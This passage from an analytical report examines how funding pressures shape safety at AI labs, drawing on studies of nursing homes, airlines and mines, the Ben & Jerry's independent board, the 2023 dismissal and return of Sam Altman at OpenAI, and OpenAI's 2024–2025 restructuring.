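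A simple comparison of deaths before and after private equity firms bought the homes showed a rise of about 2 percent. However, the homes also took in healthier patients after a purchase, which would hide some of the harm. To deal with this, Gupta and colleagues used how far each patient lived from a private equity home. Distance strongly affected whether patients went to one, because people tend to choose a home nearby, but it was unrelated to how sick they appeared to be. Using this method, the researchers estimated that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by 11 percent. This estimate depends on the assumption that distance affects deaths only through the choice of home. The buyers also preferred larger homes in cities, so the result may not hold for other homes.

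Staffing changes are a likely explanation for the extra deaths. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who do the most medical work, and the sickest patients seem to have received care as good as before. The extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients. Meanwhile, the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

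Nursing homes also provide some evidence about the effects of relying on a paying customer. Quality fell most in the homes that relied more heavily on Medicare, although government programmes supply 75 percent of the average home's revenue and should therefore have great power over it. Gupta and colleagues suggest the reason is that patients experience the care but don't pay for it. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory similarly holds that a customer can enforce only what it can observe. A large government contract would therefore make an AI lab safer only if the agency tested for safety and was prepared to pay for it.

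Private equity owners are not always bad for safety. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) matched injury records to 244 listed American companies that private equity firms had bought, and compared them with similar workplaces. Injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 percent from the four years before a purchase to the four years after. Government inspectors also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries. Executives told the researchers that the new owners had monitored operations more closely.

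The two results may differ because the company bears more of the cost when a worker is injured than when a patient is neglected. After an injury, the company loses working time and may be fined. Companies whose injuries fell more were also more likely to reach a stock market listing, which is usually the most profitable way for the owner to sell. A frail patient who receives too little care may not be able to judge it or move elsewhere, so the company keeps getting paid. The dangers that AI labs were founded to prevent are more like the patient's case, since most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no contract with the company that made it.

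Research on stock market listings is just as mixed. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and linked the difference to closer attention from regulators and the press. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies. But *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that American coal mines became less safe under listed owners, mainly at those where productivity rose the most and at those whose previous private owner had stronger local ties. A listing alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a lab will become more careful. It matters more whether outsiders can see the lab's safety problems, and whether the listing replaces an owner who cared about the people at risk.

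### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company known for its progressive politics, in 2000, it accepted a special board meant to protect the company's mission from its new owner. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the arrangement. Nine of the 11 seats were for independent directors, who chose their own successors, and Unilever could not dismiss them. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff.

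For about 20 years the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 to drop a plan to close a Vermont factory, and that the closure would have devastated the local economy.

The board broke openly with Unilever in July 2021, when it decided over Unilever's objections not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The directors opposed sales in the West Bank and other territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and Israeli law barred Zinger from excluding only those areas. After the announcement, at least six American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and Zinger sued both companies.

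Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him the rights to the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew version of the brand. He no longer needed a licence that Ben & Jerry's could refuse to renew, so he could sell the ice cream there for as long as he liked.

The board sued Unilever, and they settled that December. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The two sides later set the almond purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years. By November 2024 they were in court again, with the board accusing Unilever of blocking donations and social media posts, which Unilever denied.

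In late 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for the Ben & Jerry's board that disqualified its chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the parent company's two appointees by January 2026. The former directors have challenged the changes in court, and Magnum has reportedly said it will appoint a new independent chair.

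The board could object to how Unilever used the brand, but Unilever controlled the money and the staff, and could give away the Israeli business. This is roughly what resource dependence theory would predict. Such a board can sometimes win, as this one did in 2008 if its own account is right, but it lost the dispute over the Israeli business when that became very expensive for Unilever.

### Do OpenAI and Anthropic repeat the design?

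Fried and Reiter call the independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people whom investors did not choose but who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually worry that such guardians will do too little, giving way because the company needs money and talent. The *Amoral Drift* chapter makes this kind of argument about employees and suppliers with large stakes. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, because nobody can dismiss them for bad judgment and no bonus can reward them for pursuing an open-ended mission well. They may therefore hurt both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

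Fried and Reiter count only three companies in which guardians could override investors and the mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia doesn't qualify because it has no outside investors. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, has both investors and a controlling foundation, but their aims largely agree. In their view, OpenAI had its own double trouble when its board tried to dismiss Altman. The attempt failed and nearly destroyed the company, most of the directors lost their seats, and several researchers who cared most about safety eventually left. Anthropic has avoided such a crisis so far, perhaps because a large enough majority of its shareholders can remove its guardians. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this "kill switch" also makes the guardians less able to protect the public.

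They also argue that if only one or two labs have guardians, then when one of those labs gives up a profitable but dangerous product, a rival may sell it instead, and the public gains little.

There is a good reply to the claim that guardians damage their own mission, based largely on facts that Fried and Reiter report. Two failures are little evidence, and one of them followed two decades in which the arrangement worked well enough. It also matters what would have happened without guardians. An ordinary Unilever subsidiary would probably have renewed Zinger's licence, and the ice cream would have stayed on sale in the West Bank anyway. The board made those sales harder to stop in future, but it also obtained money for Palestinian farmers that Unilever would have had no reason to offer. From the directors' point of view, that result is disappointing but hardly the opposite of their mission.

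The harm to investors is also less certain than it looks. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing financial results then. Some harm to investors is also part of a guardian's role. OpenAI told its early investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and Fried and Reiter accept that guardians who cost investors money while advancing the mission would be working as intended.

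Ben & Jerry's directors also had much less power than OpenAI's, who controlled the whole business. The defeat of Ben & Jerry's directors could be a reason to give guardians more control over money and assets rather than do without them. This argument fits OpenAI less well, because its directors had full legal control and still lost. Fried and Reiter argue persuasively that investors take a risk when they buy into such a company. They have less evidence that the public would be better off without guardians, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's are socially desirable. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, though most of the events are in public court filings.

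### Why AI labs are harder to study

Researchers could measure the effect of money on safety in airlines and nursing homes because they had many accidents and deaths to count. Rose's data contained about 980 airline accidents, and even that was barely enough. Suppose that two groups of airlines make the same number of flights and the richer group has 7.4 percent fewer accidents. By a rough calculation, a researcher would need about 2,900 accidents in total to notice the difference. If each group has about n accidents, chance alone will typically make the two counts differ by a fraction of about √(2/n), and 7.4 percent is twice that fraction when n is about 1,460. An effect ten times as large would need far fewer accidents, but no study of another industry gives a reason to expect one.

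AI companies offer no comparable data series. Only a few labs work at the frontier, they release a small number of important models each year, and they have no shared definition of an accident. The disasters that worry their founders most would be rare, and a lab could run a serious risk of one for years without anything going wrong.

Counting smaller incidents would help only if labs reported them in the same way. Rose had this problem with airline incidents, the near misses and hazards that fell short of an accident. Careful airlines may have reported more incidents, which would make them look more dangerous, and airlines in financial trouble may have reported fewer. She trusted the accident figures more because a damaged aircraft is difficult to hide, which is less true of much that goes wrong inside an AI lab.

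The effect sizes from airlines, mines and nursing homes therefore cannot be applied to AI. The mechanisms are more likely to apply, because they depend on ordinary features of a business. Safety work is tempting to cut when money is short, slowing down costs more when demand is high, and owners take more care over harms they will have to pay for. Researchers have to look at individual decisions to find out whether these pressures determine what a frontier lab does.

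## OpenAI, Microsoft and the failed dismissal of Sam Altman, 2019–2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within five days. The episode is unusually well documented because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed the nonprofit he had helped to fund. He lost in May 2026 (University of Western Australia, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*), but the case made many internal emails, text messages and depositions public. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and noted that they are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims. They are good evidence of what people wrote at the time but weaker evidence of what they usually discussed.

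### The argument over money and control

OpenAI first relied on gifts and discounted computing. Musk gave about $38 million, and Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. When Amazon's contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman disliked the terms Amazon wanted and moved OpenAI to Microsoft. He told Musk that Microsoft had agreed to donate $50 million of computing over three years. OpenAI was still small enough to change suppliers when one asked for too much.

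In 2017 the founders concluded that building artificial general intelligence would take far more money than donors would give. According to the undisputed facts in the judge's January 2026 ruling in Musk's case (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Musk also wanted control of any for-profit company. Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence.

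That September, Musk told the others he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman and Brockman assured him that they would. But in private notes that autumn, Brockman wrote that if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months later, any claim of commitment would have been "a lie". In another entry, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Musk left the board in February 2018.

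OpenAI's first conflict with a funder was with a donor who demanded that it keep its nonprofit form. The founders gave him the assurance he wanted and started looking for money elsewhere, which is one of the responses Emerson described. Brockman's notes suggest that personal wealth was part of the attraction, but the founders could also have wanted investors for the sake of the mission. When the judge asked Sutskever at the trial whether the technology could have become powerful without a lot of capital, he compared the difference to that between an ant and a cat. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as adding, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer."

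### Microsoft's doubts and its three investments

Microsoft was slow to become OpenAI's main backer. In 2017 OpenAI asked it for 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft cloud executive told chief executive Satya Nadella that the cost made it a "non-starter", and Google got the contract. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used for training). Microsoft's head of AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. When Scott heard about OpenAI's commercial plans that March, he wondered whether its big donors knew about them.

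Microsoft changed its mind because it feared Google. In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far ahead Google was in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own models, but Nadella and Scott decided that OpenAI's work on large language models was the better bet.

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a capped-profit company that Microsoft could invest in, and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there from the nonprofit. In July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and became the only supplier of cloud computing to both organizations. Microsoft also got the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source.

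The deal gave Microsoft a say in OpenAI's governance too. Certain "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure, needed the approval of investors who had put in a majority of the money. Microsoft had put in 85 percent, which gave it an effective veto. The 2019 and 2021 agreements also let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreements left it out.

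In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's most capable language model at the time. Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". At a meeting that October, Microsoft executives discussed the impression that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI. The licence fits the dependence account because an investor that pays for a model has an obvious reason to keep it from rivals. But a lab worried about misuse might also have kept GPT-3 closed, and OpenAI had begun a staged release of the previous model, GPT-2, before Microsoft invested.

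Two more investments followed, and each came with wider rights to OpenAI's technology and a commitment by Microsoft to build more supercomputing capacity.

| Date | Invested | Most that Microsoft could take out | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 | 6 |
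| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo that put the return on the $13 billion at $92 billion, a figure that became famous at the trial. It equals the sum of the three limits, so it was probably the most Microsoft could earn under its contracts, although press reports call it a projection. The limits also put the cap on the first $1 billion at 20 times the investment, well below the 100 times that Ebrahim gives. After four of the yearly 20% increases, the $60 billion limit would have risen to about $124 billion (60 × 1.2⁴) and the total to about $156 billion.

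In July 2019, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, pointed out that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from cloud fees, which had no cap.

### Dependence in both directions

While negotiating the 2021 investment, Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was willing to "move significantly from the term sheet" (the draft terms) and that he wanted to make Microsoft a lot of money quickly. Microsoft's influence was clearest in 2022. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most inside the company that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach that figure to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI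 responded by expanding its sales operation and its business with companies.

This is direct evidence that a backer's condition changed what OpenAI worked on, but only indirect evidence about safety, because GeekWire describes no messages about shortening a test or dropping a safeguard to reach the target. A revenue target could still affect safety by taking staff and attention away from it, much as higher metal prices led mines to put production first.

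OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the independent directors on the nonprofit board responsible for OpenAI's mission, testified that they learned of it from screenshots on social media. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months but accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release. Six weeks after the release, Altman asked Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whether he had "any preference" about when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT. Nadella replied that sooner was best, and the paid version launched on 1 February.

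Microsoft was becoming dependent as well. In April 2022, as it prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built its personal computer around an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier, which ended up with the more valuable business. GeekWire reported that Nadella, testifying at the trial, called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it took scarce chips away from its own AI teams and accepted "a massive dependency on OpenAI".

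In Casciaro and Piskorski's terms, the two companies had high mutual dependence, and it is hard to tell which had more power over the other. Microsoft told the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this and said it alone decided which models to build and how to divide its resources between research, safety and products. In September 2024, OpenAI described potential levers Microsoft held over five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using them. The CMA removed the details from its published decision.

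The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The regulator gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing. Its conclusion is therefore weak evidence about the balance of power in November 2023, when Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

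### The board's case against Altman

At the start of November 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer website Quora, were independent and held no shares in the company. The board governed all of OpenAI's activities, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Microsoft's veto did not help it block a dismissal, because it had no governance rights over the nonprofit. In January it had also lost the right to appoint a director, who might have warned it.

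Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, published in part as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left for other reasons. At the request of the three independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to those directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he knew of them.

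Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, by then chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with other people the memo named, and said this had not occurred to him. He also said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. At noon California time on Friday, they told Altman he was dismissed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had only 10 to 15 minutes' notice, from a call Murati made to Nadella and Scott. The board said publicly that it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The board also removed Brockman as a director. Within hours, he resigned from the company, as did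 Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

Nadella texted Altman early on Saturday to say he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could hire Altman and his colleagues as soon as the state registry opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, almost twice what it had invested in OpenAI. The estimate included the value of shares the employees had not yet fully earned.

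Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. A merger would have given the board experienced leaders and researchers who did not depend on Altman. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not specify.

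On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman would lead a new AI research lab at Microsoft. Nadella later said this was "definitely not my preferred thing". He testified that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed an open letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to a timeline in Search Engine Journal, 701 of 778 employees signed, or 90 percent. Employees also had to consider a pending sale of their shares, which eventually went ahead at the $80 billion valuation reported in the *Amoral Drift* chapter. That day Nadella signalled that Microsoft would seek changes to OpenAI's governance and said that "surprises are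 bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

Early on Tuesday Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. Altman spent much of the day negotiating with the remaining directors and Microsoft over a new board. Shortly after 10 p.m. OpenAI announced that he would return as chief executive, but not as a director. Microsoft (2023) published a statement in which Altman said he was coming back with Nadella's support.

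By Wednesday, Meyer (2023) had described the result as a victory for Microsoft in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him when the changes took effect a week later. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reports that Microsoft had also pushed for a place in the boardroom. The new board gave it a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following July, saying that it was confident in OpenAI's direction.

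### Microsoft's candidates for the board

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith to ask which directors they could accept. The court first released the thread with the names blacked out, then released it unredacted when Nadella testified in May 2026. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* lists the people they discussed, who included former heads of Xerox, LinkedIn and the Gates Foundation. The American Bazaar reported from the trial that Microsoft had suggested 13 or 14 candidates and that none of them got a seat at first. The thread contains roughly that many names. Nadella himself had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former Gates Foundation head, who joined the board in March 2024.

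Microsoft's objections to board candidates are more revealing than its suggestions. Nadella and Scott opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Nadella also opposed Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that he objected because of their ties to competitors, and neither joined the board. Smith objected to Summers, whom he called "so mercurial" and "too risky". But when Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with it", Nadella asked for Summers' phone number, and Summers joined the board.

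Nadella argued in his defence that Altman had started these discussions, and that the board could have ignored Nadella without Microsoft being able to do anything about it. This may all be true, but it is also what the theory predicts when one side has power it does not need to use. Altman and the board needed Microsoft to keep supplying money and computing, so they had a reason to find directors it would accept, even though it had no right to reject any. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff, quoted in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*, saw a conflict of interest because a man with a duty to maximize Microsoft's profits had vetted the directors of a charity.

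Another of Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that he wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". His answer is weak evidence of indifference to safety, because the company was close to collapse. But an investor who chooses directors for stability will tend to pick people who are unlikely to dismiss the chief executive, and the power to dismiss him was the strongest one the board had for protecting OpenAI's mission. In August 2024, OpenAI added a director with technical expertise in safety, the AI professor Zico Kolter, who now chairs its safety committee.

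### Why the directors gave way

The dependence account explains the outcome well. The directors had full legal control of OpenAI but could not run it without its staff. Several hundred people who threaten to resign together would normally struggle to find a new employer with billions of dollars and an enormous amount of computing. Microsoft had the supercomputers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and was ready to match their pay. Staff could therefore leave and lose little, and the directors would have been left in charge of a company with hardly anyone in it.

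Microsoft's offer would have put much less pressure on the directors if employees had not wanted to follow Altman. In that case, Microsoft might have hired him and Brockman while OpenAI carried on under Shear. Sutskever had expected something like this, since he thought the employees would not "feel strongly either way". The directors lost to their main investor and their staff together, and it is hard to tell how much of the pressure came from each. None of the messages GeekWire quotes shows Microsoft threatening to cut off OpenAI's money or computing.

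The reason for the dismissal also matters, because Altman's return would be strong evidence that financial pressure can override safety concerns if the board had dismissed him for releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm read more than 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people and found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

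This review should be read with some caution because a committee of the board formed in the settlement that brought Altman back commissioned it, and OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI released only a summary. But Toner, one of the directors who had lost their seats, gave a similar account under oath. She testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). She had no obvious reason to play down any safety dispute.

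However, trust and safety are harder to separate than the review suggests. A part-time board can only judge whether a model is safe to release if the chief executive tells it the truth. One complaint in Sutskever's memo alleged that Altman had misrepresented to Murati what a company lawyer thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo, a model released that autumn, through OpenAI's internal safety review. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* reports that McCauley told the jury about a similar claim. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had opposed it. The episode shows why directors with a safety mission would care about candour, but it is poor evidence that Altman bypassed a safeguard.

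The board's own conduct provides a rival explanation, since an incompetent dismissal can fail even at a company that doesn't depend on an outside investor. The directors gave no public examples of deceit, and according to WilmerHale they acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Nadella testified that his first concern was whether there had been serious wrongdoing and that he never got a clear answer. He called the dismissal "amateur city". If the board had shown employees and Microsoft solid evidence of deceit, some employees might have stayed and Microsoft might have hesitated to give Altman a new lab.

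The staff's motives are also unclear. Brockman, Pachocki and others resigned on Friday, two days before Microsoft announced any jobs, which suggests loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. Most employees signed the letter on Monday, when they could expect work at Microsoft and stood to lose a profitable share sale if OpenAI collapsed. Microsoft's $25 billion averages about $32 million for each of 778 people, although senior staff would have received far more than others. But employees who believed the mission needed the team to stay together would also have signed.

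The directors could not settle what to do by appealing to OpenAI's mission. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be right, but he did not think the company was in them, and he came to support Altman's return. He held OpenAI shares and said he had not been worried about losing them. If that is true, at least one director changed sides for reasons other than money.

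The episode is therefore weak evidence for the dependence account. OpenAI had presented a mostly independent board as the protection for its mission, and that board lost most of its members when it used its main power against the wishes of the staff and the largest investor. But loyalty to Altman and a badly handled dismissal could have produced the same result, and nobody has shown that OpenAI gave up a particular safety measure to get him back.

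### Documents that would separate the explanations

Messages among the four directors between Saturday and Tuesday would be the most useful evidence. If the directors discussed losing Microsoft's computing or its next payment, the investor's power decided the matter, but if they discussed only resignations, the staff's power did. Microsoft's own messages from then could show whether anyone proposed slowing deliveries of computing or withholding money. The deleted passages in OpenAI's submission to the CMA would also help, because OpenAI gave the regulator examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage, and some may date from that week.

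WilmerHale's full report and interview notes would show how the firm separated a loss of trust in Altman from a concern about safety. The distinction depends on what the directors thought he was hiding. If several of them told the lawyers that he had misled them about safety reviews, the summary's finding would be technically correct but misleading.

About 90 percent of staff signed the letter, so the times of the signatures would be more informative than the names, together with each employee's shareholding and length of service. If money drove the revolt, people with a lot of unsold shares should have signed early, and newcomers with few shares late or not at all. If the order had more to do with how closely people had worked with Altman, loyalty would be the better explanation. The draft terms of the share sale matter too, because if the buyers had made his return a condition of going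 ahead, every shareholder at OpenAI would have had a financial reason to want him back.

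## OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025

Within a year of Altman's return, OpenAI was raising money on condition that it changed its legal form. Its leaders first proposed to give investors ordinary shares and to end the nonprofit's control of the business. After two state attorneys general intervened, OpenAI left the nonprofit in control but still gave investors the shares.

### Money that depended on a new legal form

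In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, from a group led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its move to a for-profit structure within two years. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* says only some investors had this right, and that they could also renegotiate. In Ebrahim's version the money would turn into debt, which matches a New York Times report relayed by The Peak, a business newsletter. The contracts are private, so it is hard to tell which version is right, but all of them give OpenAI a deadline of about October 2026. OpenAI expected to lose around $5 billion in 2024, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and would have struggled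 to repay $6.6 billion without finding new investors.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, attached a larger condition to its investment. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an agreement of 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, some of it from co-investors. The first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances. Otherwise it would be $10 billion. A waterfall is the rules for who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit.

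Missing the deadline would therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion, roughly its 2025 revenue. GeekWire, citing court documents, reported that the funding could not proceed at all without the conversion, but SoftBank's own announcement is better evidence of the funding terms. Under the terms it announced, the money depends on how OpenAI pays its investors, and there is no condition about who controls the company.

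### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) published its reasons for restructuring. In 2019 it had estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take about $10 billion. Large companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI argued that investors would provide money on that scale only in return for "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that under its existing structure the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

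Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would run and control the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in this. He worried that a rich nonprofit on the side would give the business too much room to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

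The complaint about the board fits the dependence account better than the mission account, because it describes the board's freedom to disregard investors as a defect. OpenAI had previously presented that freedom as a way to protect its mission.

A nonprofit has no owners who can sue its directors for giving away its assets, so American states leave much of the enforcement to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The current attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the restructuring on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced its funding round, and hired an investment bank to analyze it. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, was already investigating.

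On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

OpenAI kept the other half of the plan, which was to remove the cap on investors' profits. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This has some logic, since the cap was meant to stop a few investors from collecting most of the wealth that AGI might create, and competition could also limit their profits. But if competition would keep profits below the cap anyway, removing it should have been worth little to investors, and SoftBank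 made $20 billion of funding conditional on new payout rules. Investors may also have wanted ordinary shares because they are easier to value and sell, especially if the company goes public, which OpenAI has since postponed.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit | The public benefit corporation itself | The nonprofit, which appoints the corporation's directors |
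| Investors' profits | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| What the nonprofit receives | Whatever is left after the caps | Shares, at a value set by independent advisers | 26% of the shares, and possibly more later |
| The nonprofit's work | Controlling the business | Charity | Both |

### The shares and the deal with Microsoft

The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) committed the foundation to spending an initial $25 billion on health and on protecting society against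 the risks of AI.

Under the old rules, the foundation would have received every dollar above the investors' caps. It now gets about 26 cents of each dollar from the start, an amount that falls if OpenAI issues more shares and rises if the warrant pays out. The new arrangement is better for the foundation if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, and probably much worse if AGI makes the company as profitable as its founders imagined.

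Microsoft had to agree to the conversion. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the veto the company had held over OpenAI's major decisions since 2019 covered it. SoftBank's deadline strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position, because OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if the negotiations continued into the new year.

The two sides started far apart. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion and OpenAI's at $353 billion. In September they settled on a stake of 32.5 percent for Microsoft, which new investment then diluted to about 27 percent. OpenAI (2025) announced the other terms when the conversion closed:

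- OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.
- Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it offer to supply new computing before OpenAI could go elsewhere.
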